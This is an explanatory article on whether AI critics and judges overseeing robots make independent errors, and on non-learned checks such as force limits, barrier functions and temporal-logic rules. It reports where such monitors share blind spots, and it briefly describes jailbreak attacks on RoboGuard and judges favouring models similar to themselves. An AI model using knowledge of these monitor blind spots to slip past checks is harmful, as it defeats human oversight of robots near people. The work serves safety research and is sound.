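Suppose two models always answer with full confidence, and each gets 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 65.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

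Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. Faulty answer keys could explain some of it, since good models would all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the trend is a reason to doubt that better models will also be more independent.

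Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. After controlling for the graded models' accuracy, they found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges also favoured similar models from other families, so excluding models from the judge's own family does not remove the bias.

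### Panels of judges in 2026

Kohli's nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Whether two judges came from the same family made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different ones. The panel included only two same-developer pairs, so Kohli could not measure that gap precisely.

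The three most correlated pairs all crossed families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A developer who had paired a robot using that Gemini model with that Claude model as a critic, hoping for independence, would have chosen the least independent of the 36 pairs. Newer versions may behave differently, and Kohli tested the models on judging how pairs of sentences relate, which has little to do with robots. Still, the result shows why developers need to measure the correlation between the particular models they plan to pair.

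Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it appears. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Some of these errors are debatable, because people often disagree about the same sentences. But a similar calculation found that groups of ten people gave the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity alone does not explain why the models gave the equivalent of so few.

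Adding many more models barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same kind of task and again got the equivalent of about two votes. Choosing the judges more carefully worked better. When they replaced at most two members of a panel made up of the five or seven most accurate judges, the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56% by their measure, and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, because a strong model adds little to a panel that already contains others with the same weaknesses.

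In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from diversity. They asked seven models from different families whether the text of an online product listing supported a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand. Each model answered under three different prompts, which made 21 judges. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 when the same model answered under two prompts and 0.34 between models from different families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

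At equal cost, three judges from different families were also more accurate than one model under three prompts, at 91.8% on average against 89.9%. An expert who audited 100 of the unanimous verdicts overturned none, a far better record than Kohli's judges had. The task probably explains much of the difference from Kohli's results, since it is usually clearer whether a listing mentions silver than whether one sentence implies another. The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review when the panel agreed with them.

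### What the two correlations mean for a pair of critics

By the formula for the effective number of checks, two critics with a correlation of 0.53 are worth 1.3 independent ones, and two with a correlation of 0.34 are worth 1.5. That sounds like a trivial gain. For a robot, however, it is more useful to ask how many hazards get past both critics. If each misses a share m of hazards and their misses have correlation r, the joint-failure formula becomes:

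chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each critic misses 10% of hazards, one critic alone lets through 100 out of 1,000. Adding a second critic that uses the same model with a new prompt reduces this to 58, while adding one from another model family reduces it to 41, about 30% fewer. Two critics with independent errors would let through only 10, so changing the family achieves about a third of the further reduction that full independence would bring.

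This calculation applies correlations from product listings to missed hazards, so it illustrates the size of the effect rather than predicting it. The benefit also depends on which checker the developer is replacing. Scarinci and colleagues' figure of 0.53 is for the same model asked twice. With Kohli's figures for two different models from one developer, a second critic would catch 51% of the hazards the first missed, compared with 55% for a critic from another developer. Using a different model may therefore matter more than using a different developer.

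A critic from another family can be somewhat weaker than the original critic and still be worth using. The original misses 10% of hazards. At a correlation of 0.34, the other critic could miss up to about 18% and still protect as well as a second call to the original. If it misses more than that, the developer would do better to call the original critic again.

### Vetoes, votes and lost tasks

The judge panels decided by majority vote, whereas a safety critic usually has a veto. If only one of three checkers recognises the kitten, the two that share the blind spot outvote it, but with a veto its rejection would be enough. The panels' small gains in accuracy therefore understate what a critic with different blind spots could contribute to safety.

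But a veto also lets any one critic block a good task. AutoRT's critic wrongly rejected 12% of acceptable tasks. The table below assumes that each critic misses 10% of hazards and wrongly rejects 10% of good tasks, and that wrong rejections are as correlated between critics as missed hazards are.

| Second critic with a veto | Correlation | Hazards accepted, per 1,000 | Good tasks rejected, per 1,000 |
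|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 100 |
| Same model, new prompt | 0.53 | 58 | 142 |
| Different family | 0.34 | 41 | 159 |
| Fully independent | 0 | 10 | 190 |

Using critics from different families lets fewer hazards through but rejects more good tasks, because critics that disagree more often reject more proposals between them. Hazards are also rare. If 1 in 100 proposals is hazardous, then in 100,000 proposals the critic from another family stops 59 more hazards and about 5,900 more good tasks, or roughly 100 good tasks for each hazard. A robot gathering training data can try something else when a good task is rejected, but a robot helping a person with a particular job cannot, and its owner might switch off a critic that refuses too often.

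Majority voting rejects far fewer good tasks than giving each critic a veto, but it accepts many more hazards. Three independent critics with these error rates would accept 2.8% of hazards and reject 2.8% of good tasks if the majority decided. If each had a veto, they would accept 0.1% of hazards and reject 27.1% of good tasks.

A middle course is to let the robot proceed when both critics accept, drop the task when both reject, and ask a person when they disagree. With a correlation of 0.34, about 12% of all proposals would go to the person. Among 1,000 hazards, the two critics would reject 841 and refer 119 to the person, but 41 would still get through because both critics accept them.

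### When disagreement reveals an error

Two models can have correlated errors overall and still disagree often enough to be useful. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then measured how improbable the answer's words were according to a second model, on the theory that an improbable answer is more likely to be wrong. This method needs no answer key, and the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

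Each signal's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the second model's surprise scored 0.73, and the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The second model doesn't have to be larger to expose confident mistakes. One of the best results came from two models of similar size but different families. Qwen-7B's surprise at OLMo-7B's answers scored 0.90, while OLMo-7B's own uncertainty was no better than guessing.

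The checker does need to know something the first model does not. On trivia questions, a larger gap in ability between the two models helped. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was about equally accurate, the score for spotting errors fell to 0.42, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana conclude that disagreement stops being informative when the two models have the same gaps in knowledge. A checker from the same family can also work well, as when Qwen-7B scored 0.84 at spotting the errors of a much smaller Qwen model.

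How the second model is used also matters. When Gorbett and Jana asked it whether the answer was right, it scored 0.52 on the academic test and 0.60 on school maths. When they had it answer the question itself and compared the two answers, the scores were 0.76 and 0.90. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at direct verdicts. AutoRT's critic was asked to approve tasks, but these results suggest having a robot's outside checker identify objects independently. Software could ask a second VLM what is on the floor, without mentioning the word "toy", and compare its answer with the first model's. If one model reports a toy and the other a cat, the robot can call a supervisor even if both models are confident.

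Vision research also offers some support. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to find the words that VLMs had hallucinated. Several fine-tuned VLMs each marked the false passages, and a majority vote decided which characters to flag. The entry ranked first in three of four languages. The models also tended to disagree where human annotators did, so their disagreement can help identify ambiguous cases. The ranking doesn't separate the effect of model diversity from that of fine-tuning.

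### Separate gate models on robots

The most relevant robot experiment is in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). General-purpose AI models can now control a robot arm directly, choosing each movement from camera images. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, RoboRisk, to measure how often such models cause harm, and a safety layer, LEASH, to prevent it.

RoboRisk has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm. In some, the instruction itself is harmful, such as to put a phone into a bowl of water. In others, the goal is fine but the direct route is dangerous, as when a laptop lies between a cup of water and its coaster. A hazard may also appear midway, as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into. The remaining tasks involve misleading notes in the scene or facts the robot has to remember, such as an allergy. People judged every run and counted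 near misses as harm.

LEASH adds three gates to the planner, the model that controls the arm. The task gate reviews the instruction before work starts. The action gate reviews each proposed movement. The commit gate reviews opening the gripper and pouring, two steps that may be impossible to undo, just before they happen. Each gate sends the current images and the proposal to a decision model, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1 instead of writing an answer. If the score is too low, the gate blocks the proposal. Only the task gate can end the task, so after any other rejection the planner can look again and try something else.

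| Planner | Harm in simulation, without LEASH | Harm in simulation, with LEASH | Harm on physical robot, without LEASH | Harm on physical robot, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
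| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Each simulated percentage comes from 276 runs. The experiments comprised 3,312 simulated and 143 physical runs, including the comparisons between gate models. Harm fell for every planner, and the simulated reductions for the three GPT planners are too large to be due to chance. The physical results are less certain, because a robot that caused harm in a fifth of its tasks would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 13 tasks without causing any.

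The remaining harm came mainly from weaker planners. Luna and Grok often ignored instructions and moved the arm erratically. A gate that judges the meaning of an action may not prevent this. At least 25 of Luna's unsafe actions passed the action gate. Gemini 4 Argon was a capable planner, but 13 of its unsafe actions also passed. It caused harm in 9 of 45 simulated runs with an unexpected event, compared with 8 without LEASH.

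The vetoes interfered less with task success than the table of paired critics would suggest. The share of runs that ended both safely and successfully rose for every planner, including from 79.0% to 80.8% for Astra in simulation. Being able to try another route clearly helps, though each new attempt is also another chance for an unsafe action to fall in the gate's blind spot. Despite the average gain, Astra's safe successes on the simulated memory tasks fell from 67% to 49%. On the physical robot, Astra, Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or place a knife beside one, with or without LEASH.

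### How much of the gain comes from a different model

Zhu and colleagues tried two fast decision models as gates, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. With Astra as the planner, the harm rate in simulation was 0% with Jev and 0.4% with the Decisions API, a difference of one run. With Sol, the rate was 1.4% with either gate. With Luna, it was 12.7% with Jev and 14.5% with the Decisions API. Jev was much better as a task gate, blocking about 52% of unsafe goals compared with 20% for the Decisions API.

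Jev's advantage could come entirely from being more accurate, rather than from belonging to a different model family. All three of these planners are OpenAI models, but Zhu and colleagues do not name Jev's developer, so its family is unknown. They also tried GPT-6 Luna as the gate for Astra. Luna comes from the same developer as Astra, yet it was the most accurate of the three gates. It allowed no harm and raised safe successes to 88.4%, compared with 80.8% for Jev. It was slower, taking about 12 seconds per review instead of 2 or less. Here the quality of the gate mattered more than any visible penalty for shared family, although harm was already zero with Jev, so Luna could not reduce it further.

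Besides the gates, LEASH gives the planner a safety policy of 13 written rules, which the planners tested without LEASH did not receive. The policy may account for much of the improvement. As a task gate, the Decisions API blocked only 4 of 87 runs with a harmful instruction, yet Astra caused no harm in any of them, so the planner or the later gates must have stopped the other 83. With Jev, the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe goals, and Zhu and colleagues credit the planner, guided by the policy, with refusing the rest. They did not test the policy and the gates separately because of the cost.

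The planner and the gates also share the policy and the camera images. A rule missing from the policy is missing for all of them. Several rules, including one against carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry, closely match the benchmark's hazards, so the policy may work less well on dangers that its authors did not think of. Jev's accuracy as a task gate for Astra fell from 81% in simulation to 73% on the physical robot, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the lower quality of the real camera images caused the drop. A gate from another family would have received the same images.

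The reported accuracies also don't measure how often the gates miss a hazard. With Astra and Sol as planners, more than 99.9% of the actions that the later gates approved were safe. But these planners seldom proposed anything unsafe once they had the policy, so even a gate that approved everything might have scored well. To calculate a miss rate, Zhu and colleagues would need to know how many of the blocked actions were actually unsafe, which they can't observe because those actions never ran.

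Other robot research leaves the same gap. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examines plans that five small language models wrote for 71 household-robot instructions. All five left out necessary actions, added needless ones and put steps in the wrong order. This shows that the models make the same kinds of error, but not that they fail on the same instructions. An experiment on family diversity would keep the planner, images and rules fixed and compare equally accurate gates from different families. Neither study does this, and no published robot experiment appears to have either.

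## Checks that do not rely on a learned model

A critic from another model family still shares some of the first critic's errors. A non-learned check uses a sensor threshold, a fixed rule or a proof, so it shares no training with either critic. Even a crude check can add more protection than another critic. In the earlier example with a 5% blind spot, a third critic would stop only two or three of the 53 hazards that the first two missed. A force limit that stops one hazard in five, whatever its kind, would stop about 11.

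Real force limits stop only some hazards, so they would help less if the blind spot were small, soft things like kittens. Fixed rules also need facts, such as how far away an object is or whether it is a knife. If a VLM supplies those facts, its mistakes carry over to the rule. How independent a check is therefore depends on where its inputs come from.

### Force limits and stop buttons

Ahn and colleagues report that AutoRT's robots paused whenever the force on their joints exceeded a threshold. This check uses only force readings from the arm, so it doesn't depend on what the VLM called the object. It helps with rule E1, which bans lifting anything heavier than a book, because the load on the joints rises as soon as the arm starts to lift.

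The force threshold cannot be very low, because an arm that lifts books must tolerate their weight, about 10 newtons for a one-kilogram book. A young kitten weighs about the same or less, so the arm could pick one up without pausing. In a collision, the threshold takes effect only after the arm has touched someone, so it reduces the harm but does not prevent the contact.

AutoRT's stop buttons also work whatever the models have concluded, but somebody has to notice the danger and press one in time.

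A stop is "safety-rated" if its whole chain, from sensor to brakes, has passed an assessment against a functional-safety standard. The assessment covers how often the chain could fail and what happens when a part breaks. Google DeepMind warns that its models' ability to stop for people is not safety-rated, which means it has not passed such an assessment, however well the models perform in demonstrations. Ahn and colleagues do not mention a safety rating for AutoRT's force limit.

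### Boundaries, speed and distance

Each AutoRT robot also had to stay inside a bounding box, a set region of the building. This check used coordinates chosen by people and the robot's estimate of its own position, not the VLM's description of the scene. A one-metre error in the position estimate would shift the boundary by a metre.

Limits like this are easy to state and enforce. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, describes a test of DroneServer, software that sits between a language model and a drone. In 110 simulated trials designed to make the drone leave its permitted zone, the model declined 48 commands and the server blocked the other 62, so no drone left the zone. Without the server, the model would have been the only protection, and it went along with more than half of the commands.

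Speed and separation limits keep a robot far enough from people to stop before contact. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 0.5 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm about 0.13, so the system must start reacting when they are at least 0.77 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error. If the arm moves more slowly, it can work a little closer to people.

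A laser scanner can measure the distance without identifying anything, and the rule can then treat every nearby object as a person. That works for a robot driving down a corridor, but an arm has to touch things to be useful. The rule therefore needs an exception for the object the robot is supposed to pick up. A model usually selects that object, so if the VLM labels the kitten a toy, the exception applies to the kitten.

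*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds formal proofs to a stopping rule. A small separate program has to stop a wheeled robot, meant for inspecting nuclear sites, when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The paper proves that whenever this program registers "too close", it eventually registers "stopped". Using a simplified model of the software that passes commands to the wheels, it also proves that a stop request replaces every movement command with zero speed. An error in the navigation software therefore cannot override the stop. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped for every obstacle placed in its way.

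The proofs start from the message "too close" and do not cover the laser scanner whose readings trigger it. The stopping program and the navigation software use the same scanner, so both could miss an obstacle that the laser fails to detect, such as a pane of glass. In the code that Benjumea and colleagues print, the stopping program compares the laser's shortest reading with 5 cm. The laser measures from its own position, so if it sits well inside the robot's outline and no other code corrects for this, the robot could hit something before the reading falls to 5 cm. The team presents the system as a proof of concept and aims to give the two programs separate computers and sensors.

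### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows or redirects a robot gradually as it approaches danger. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy this inequality:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The value of h may fall quickly far from the edge, where it is large, but must not fall at the edge, where it is zero.

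Suppose a gripper moves in a straight line towards a laptop and must stay at least 10 cm away. If d is the distance in metres, then h = d − 0.1. Approaching at speed v reduces h at the same rate, so the inequality becomes:

v ≤ α × (d − 0.1)

With α set to 2 per second, the gripper may approach the laptop at up to 1 metre per second when it is 60 cm away, at up to 0.2 metres per second at 20 cm, and not at all at 10 cm. If the planner outputs a speed of 0.5 metres per second at 20 cm, the filter reduces it to 0.2. In three dimensions, the filter typically selects the permitted movement closest to the planned one, so the arm may go round the laptop instead of slowing down.

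If the gripper starts outside the 10 cm margin and moves exactly as the filter allows, it will never enter the margin. But this guarantee applies only to the measured distance, so if the depth camera overestimates the distance by 15 cm, the filter still permits a speed of 0.1 metres per second when the gripper touches the laptop.

A barrier function can take d directly from a depth camera or laser and treat every surface as an obstacle, so its decision does not depend on the VLM. But it cannot prevent a hazard that involves no collision, such as carrying an open cup of coffee 30 cm above the laptop.

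To cover such hazards, some developers use a VLM to select what to protect. In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, a VLM lists the hazards, depth readings locate the objects, and a barrier function corrects the arm's movements. The filter uses the same mathematics as before, but it puts no barrier around the laptop if the VLM does not list it.

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit and the weakness of this approach. It used a different filter, which bends the arm's path around forbidden regions, but divided the work in the same way. For example, a VLM might output the rule that a cup must not pass above a laptop. A second learned model then outlines the laptop in the image, depth readings locate it in the room, and the space above it becomes forbidden.

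In simulation, a robot attempted three tasks with an avoidable hazard: moving coffee next to a laptop, opening a drawer near a plant, and carrying a dripping steak. Collision avoidance alone, which considers geometry but not what the objects are, was almost useless against these hazards. The robot completed the tasks safely in only 10%, 0% and 0% of runs. When a VLM identified the hazards, the figures were 60%, 80% and 58%.

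The filter relies on a VLM to list hazards, and VLMs miss some. When the models had to report hazards in the format the filter needs, GPT-6 missed 3.8%, GPT-4o 7.5% and Gemini ER 2 41.5%. Gemini ER 2 missed only 13.2% when it could answer a plain prompt, so the format itself can create blind spots. The VLM also works from a single image taken before the arm moves, so the filter sets no forbidden region around a kitten that wanders in later. If the same VLM also plans the task, one misreading can both produce a dangerous movement and keep the filter from blocking it.

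### Temporal-logic rules on plans

Some rules concern the order of events, such as closing the fridge after opening it. Temporal logic expresses these rules exactly, using terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software can then check a plan step by step and reject any action that would break a rule.

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, had GPT-4 translate written rules into temporal logic. "Never pick up phone", for example, becomes:

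always not is_grabbed(phone)

Human experts then verified the formulas. In simulated household tasks, a planner that had the rules only in its prompt followed them in 56% of runs, or 62% when experts clarified the wording. Enforcing GPT-4's unverified translations of the rules raised compliance to 94%, and enforcing the verified formulas raised it to 100%. With the verified formulas, the planner still completed 98% of tasks because the system explained each rejection and let it try again.

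The experts removed the translator's mistakes by verifying the formulas before the robot started work. But the software still has to determine at every step whether is_grabbed(phone) is true. In the simulated tests, Yang and colleagues took such facts from the simulator's records, and their guarantee assumes the facts are always right. If a robot relied on a VLM that labelled a phone as a calculator, is_grabbed(phone) would stay false when the robot picked up the phone, and the software would not detect that the rule had been broken. The 100% therefore measures how well the software enforces rules when its facts are correct.

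RoboGuard leaves more to the language model. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, such as not physically harming anyone. A language model applies these rules to the robot's current map of objects and places, and writes formulas such as one forbidding the robot to enter the spot where a person is standing. Ordinary software then overrides any plan that breaks a formula. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas.

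The proof does not show that the formulas are the right ones. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the formulas from the same map, so an error in the map or in the model's reasoning could affect both. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard added no constraint until the robot detected someone. If the mapping system had mistaken that person for an object, RoboGuard would not have added the constraint.

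RoboGuard mainly defends against deliberate attacks, where it has an advantage because the model that writes the formulas never receives the user's prompt. The most effective attack made the unprotected robot adopt harmful plans 92% of the time, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2%. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. Some cases required the model to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. Li and colleagues cite a later test on another benchmark in which RoboGuard cut the success rate of the same kind of attack only from 81% to 31%. Another kind of attack, conceptual deception, still succeeded 94% of the time.

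*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Amosa and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot plans anything. SafeGate extracts safety-relevant properties from the command's wording, and fixed rules decide whether to accept it. An accepted command then gets a contract that lists the conditions that must hold throughout the task, those that must hold before a step, and those that should make the robot abort. In the paper's tests, SafeGate accepted far fewer defective commands than earlier methods did. But if a kitten has been mistaken for a toy, the words "pick toy" contain no evidence of the mistake for either a fixed rule or AutoRT's critic to detect. The contract could help only if one of its conditions used a sensor reading that differs between kittens and toys.

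### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, August 2026) compares giving a model rules with also enforcing them in code. The experiment simulated a drone that searches for an injured person and a rover that drives to the position the drone reports. A language model planned each mission with the rules in its prompt. In one version, its instructions went straight to the robots. In the other, ordinary code first checked each step against the rules and the robots' reported state.

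Liu and colleagues injected eight faults. Four made a robot unavailable, two set a destination outside the permitted area, and two corrupted or removed the drone's report of where the person was. When the rules were only in the prompt, the system blocked none of the faults, and six of them led to movement in the simulation. In one case, a rover kept driving towards a forbidden destination until time ran out. When code enforced the rules, the system blocked all eight faults and did not wrongly block any of the 12 missions without faults.

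In a second set of 20 scenarios, with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, the prompt again blocked none of the eight faults and the code blocked all eight. Liu and colleagues also ran identical plans with and without enforcement in these scenarios. Without enforcement, 9 of 35 faulty or unsafe steps went through, and with it none did. Because the plans were identical, better planning cannot explain the difference.

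The test is very small. With eight faults, the 95% confidence intervals run from 68% to 100% for enforcement and from 0% to 32% for the prompt. The second set used software stand-ins for the robots. Only two runs involved physical robots, and both were demonstrations without injected faults.

The choice of faults matters more than their number, because each one broke a condition that the code already checked, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. The prompt's score of zero is more surprising, but part of the reason is that the faults in the drone's report arose only after the model had written its plan, too late for any instruction in the planning prompt to catch them.

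The code also relies on what the robots report about their availability, position and mission progress. Software could easily detect both faults in the drone's report, since one position was not a valid number and the other was missing. Liu and colleagues did not test a believable but wrong position. If the drone had mistaken a mannequin for the injured person, the coordinates it reported would have passed the check, just as a check for valid object names would accept "toy" as the label for a kitten.

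Code can catch a believable error if it has something to compare the error with. In the second set, a user asked for a cube to go to a nonexistent "rooftop helipad", and the planner quietly substituted a real location called "dropoff". The code rejected the plan because one rule requires the destination to match the user's request. A similar check for the kitten would need a second sensor whose reading could contradict the label.

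Liu and colleagues generate the rules in both the prompt and the code from one specification. This keeps the two sets of rules consistent, but anything the specification leaves out is missing from both.

### Five hazards compared

The table shows how four kinds of check would handle five hazards. The entries are based on each check's inputs, not on tests, and assume that the sensors work. The barrier function uses depth alone, and both distance-based checks make an exception for the object the robot is meant to handle. The temporal-logic rules depend on a VLM's labels.

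| Hazard | Joint-force limit | Speed and separation limit | Barrier function | Temporal-logic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person within reach | Limited: pauses after contact | Prevented | Prevented if it allows for the person's movement | Prevented if the VLM reports the person |
| An excessive load | Prevented if the threshold is low enough | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the label reveals the weight |
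| A knife taken for a spoon | Missed | Limited: keeps the arm away from people | Limited: keeps the arm away from other objects | Missed |
| A phone lowered into water | Missed | Missed | Missed | Prevented if a rule covers it and the labels are right |
| A kitten taken for a toy | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A workspace boundary would prevent any of these hazards outside the permitted area and none of them inside it.

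The checks that work without a VLM are strongest against force and collision. Only the temporal-logic rule can protect the phone, because recognizing the danger requires knowing which object is a phone and which is water, and the rule needs correct labels for that. None of the checks protects the kitten, because it is too light to trigger the force limit, the robot has permission to approach it, and its label is wrong.

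Adding a heat sensor could help. A kitten is usually warmer than its surroundings, so a rule against gripping anything clearly warmer than the room would probably protect it even if the system did not recognize it. The rule would also stop the robot from picking up a fresh cup of coffee, which may be useful because AutoRT's printed rules do not mention heat. However, someone has to think of such a rule in advance.

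### Wrong rules and unsafe stops

A check can enforce its rule perfectly and still fail because the rule is wrong. Benjumea and colleagues could prove only that their program "eventually" registers a stop, because their proof tool could not express deadlines. Software that stopped the robot a minute too late would satisfy the same formula. Language models often make this kind of mistake when they write the formal statement. In a test that Li and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Planning software could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original problem. Checking only that each translation was valid and solvable would have missed most of these errors.

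Stopping can also be dangerous. Benjumea and colleagues note that their robot might stop beside a hazard. A walking humanoid that loses power may fall, and a gripper that freezes while closed on someone's finger may keep squeezing.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child runs towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. The paper proposes that the robot instead slow down, stay 1 metre from the child rather than the usual 0.3, and put the pan somewhere farther away. This is safer, but the robot must first recognise both the child and the hot pan, which probably takes a learned model.

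### The case for modular guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that no single safeguard can cover every danger. A robot's main model may have learned to behave safely, but nothing in the model can stop the movement if it makes a mistake. A physical filter can stop the movement but cannot detect when handing someone a knife would be dangerous. A model that judges plans might detect that danger but runs too slowly to prevent a collision.

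One proposal is a guardrail outside the main model that every command must pass through. A decision gate reviews plans, and an action gate limits the robot's movements. The gates should share no parameters or training objectives with the model they check, and as little training data as possible. Developers could then test, replace and update each part separately.

The proposal also has drawbacks. If both gates apply their strictest limits, the robot may reject good plans or stop constantly. Kim and colleagues suggest letting the decision gate approve a risky plan provided the action gate can keep the necessary distance. The decision gate may also be slow, and the action gate would then restrict the robot's movements until the decision arrives.

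The main objection is that nobody can list every semantic hazard in advance. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues make this point about robots in open environments, and Benjumea and colleagues say their approach suits places like nuclear sites, where operations are tightly constrained and people can write the rules down. A home contains too many combinations of objects, people and circumstances for that. Kim and colleagues accept this, which is why their decision gate can use a learned model, as the gates in LEASH do. But they acknowledge that models from different developers may share training data and therefore fail together. A modular design confines that problem to the decision gate but cannot remove it.

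The case for an action gate that the main model cannot bypass is strong, and the robot-crew experiment supports it on a small scale. Such a gate limits a robot's speed, force and range of movement, whatever mistake led to the command. The claim that the whole architecture is necessary is harder to assess, because it rests on arguments and imagined examples rather than tests.

A developer can also list the objects a robot may touch instead of listing hazards. If a VLM identifies the permitted objects, a kitten it labels "toy" still passes. A printed tag on each permitted object, read by ordinary software, prevents this error because the kitten has no tag. This could work well in a warehouse, where the same items come through every day. It would have defeated the purpose of AutoRT, which sent robots out to practise on objects that nobody had listed.

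## How to test whether the checks are independent

A developer choosing a second model to check a robot will probably start with published scores, which usually cover each model separately. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the safety scores from Google DeepMind's launch chart for Gemini Robotics ER 2. On a test of detecting people nearby, ER 2 was right 93.0% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.4%. At those rates, ER 2 would be wrong in 70 of 1,000 cases and Sol in 166.

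You can't tell from those scores how often both models are wrong on the same case. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in about 12 of the 1,000 cases. But the scores would be the same if the models shared no errors, or if Sol were wrong in all 70 cases that ER 2 got wrong, which would make Sol useless as a second check. On following safety instructions, ER 2 scored 97.9% and Claude Opus 5 scored 95.9%. Both would fail in about 1 case in 1,200 if their errors were independent, but they could both fail in as many as 1 in 48.

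To find the true number of shared errors, someone has to compare the two models' answers case by case. Anyone who has run both models on the same test already has the data. But the count would cover only the benchmark's cases, and a robot's critic has to judge the tasks its own proposer writes.

### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind uses a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV to test whether models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., March 2025) introduced the first version, which measures how well a model's judgements of which instructions are undesirable match people's.

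The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe its three parts:

- In 319 written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth, the model must identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.
- In 287 short videos, it must recognise the danger and find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury.
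- In 164 images, it must point to objects that a robot can handle within stated limits, such as lifting no more than 20 kg.

ASIMOV-Agentic, the July 2026 benchmark for models that direct robots, tests skills such as refusing unsafe actions and asking for help. The two launch posts, one by Parada and one by Hansen and Xu, don't give ER 2's scores on it. Both posts and Google DeepMind's model card refer readers to a separate safety technical report.

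The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026. According to EconoTimes, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. That is reassuring about deliberate attacks, but a robot can also make mistakes when no one is attacking it, such as taking a kitten for a toy.

All these scores are for single models, and none measures how often a critic accepted a proposer's unsafe tasks. Jindal and colleagues used a generator model and an optional critic model to write their scenarios, but the critic's job was to improve the test data. In one of their examples, the robot had a simple clamp for a gripper and could not lift anything that would rotate out of it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which come from three different developers, all chose unsafe places to grip the object. Models broke the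 stated limits in 39% to 75% of the image cases, so some shared failures would occur by chance.

### Who made the tests

A benchmark may leave out a model family's blind spots if the same family wrote it. The table shows who made each part of the first two versions. Imagen and Veo are Google's image and video generators.

| Part | Scenes | Tasks or questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, generated images | Real robot images that Imagen 3 edited | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
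| First version, manual images | People's own photographs | People | People |
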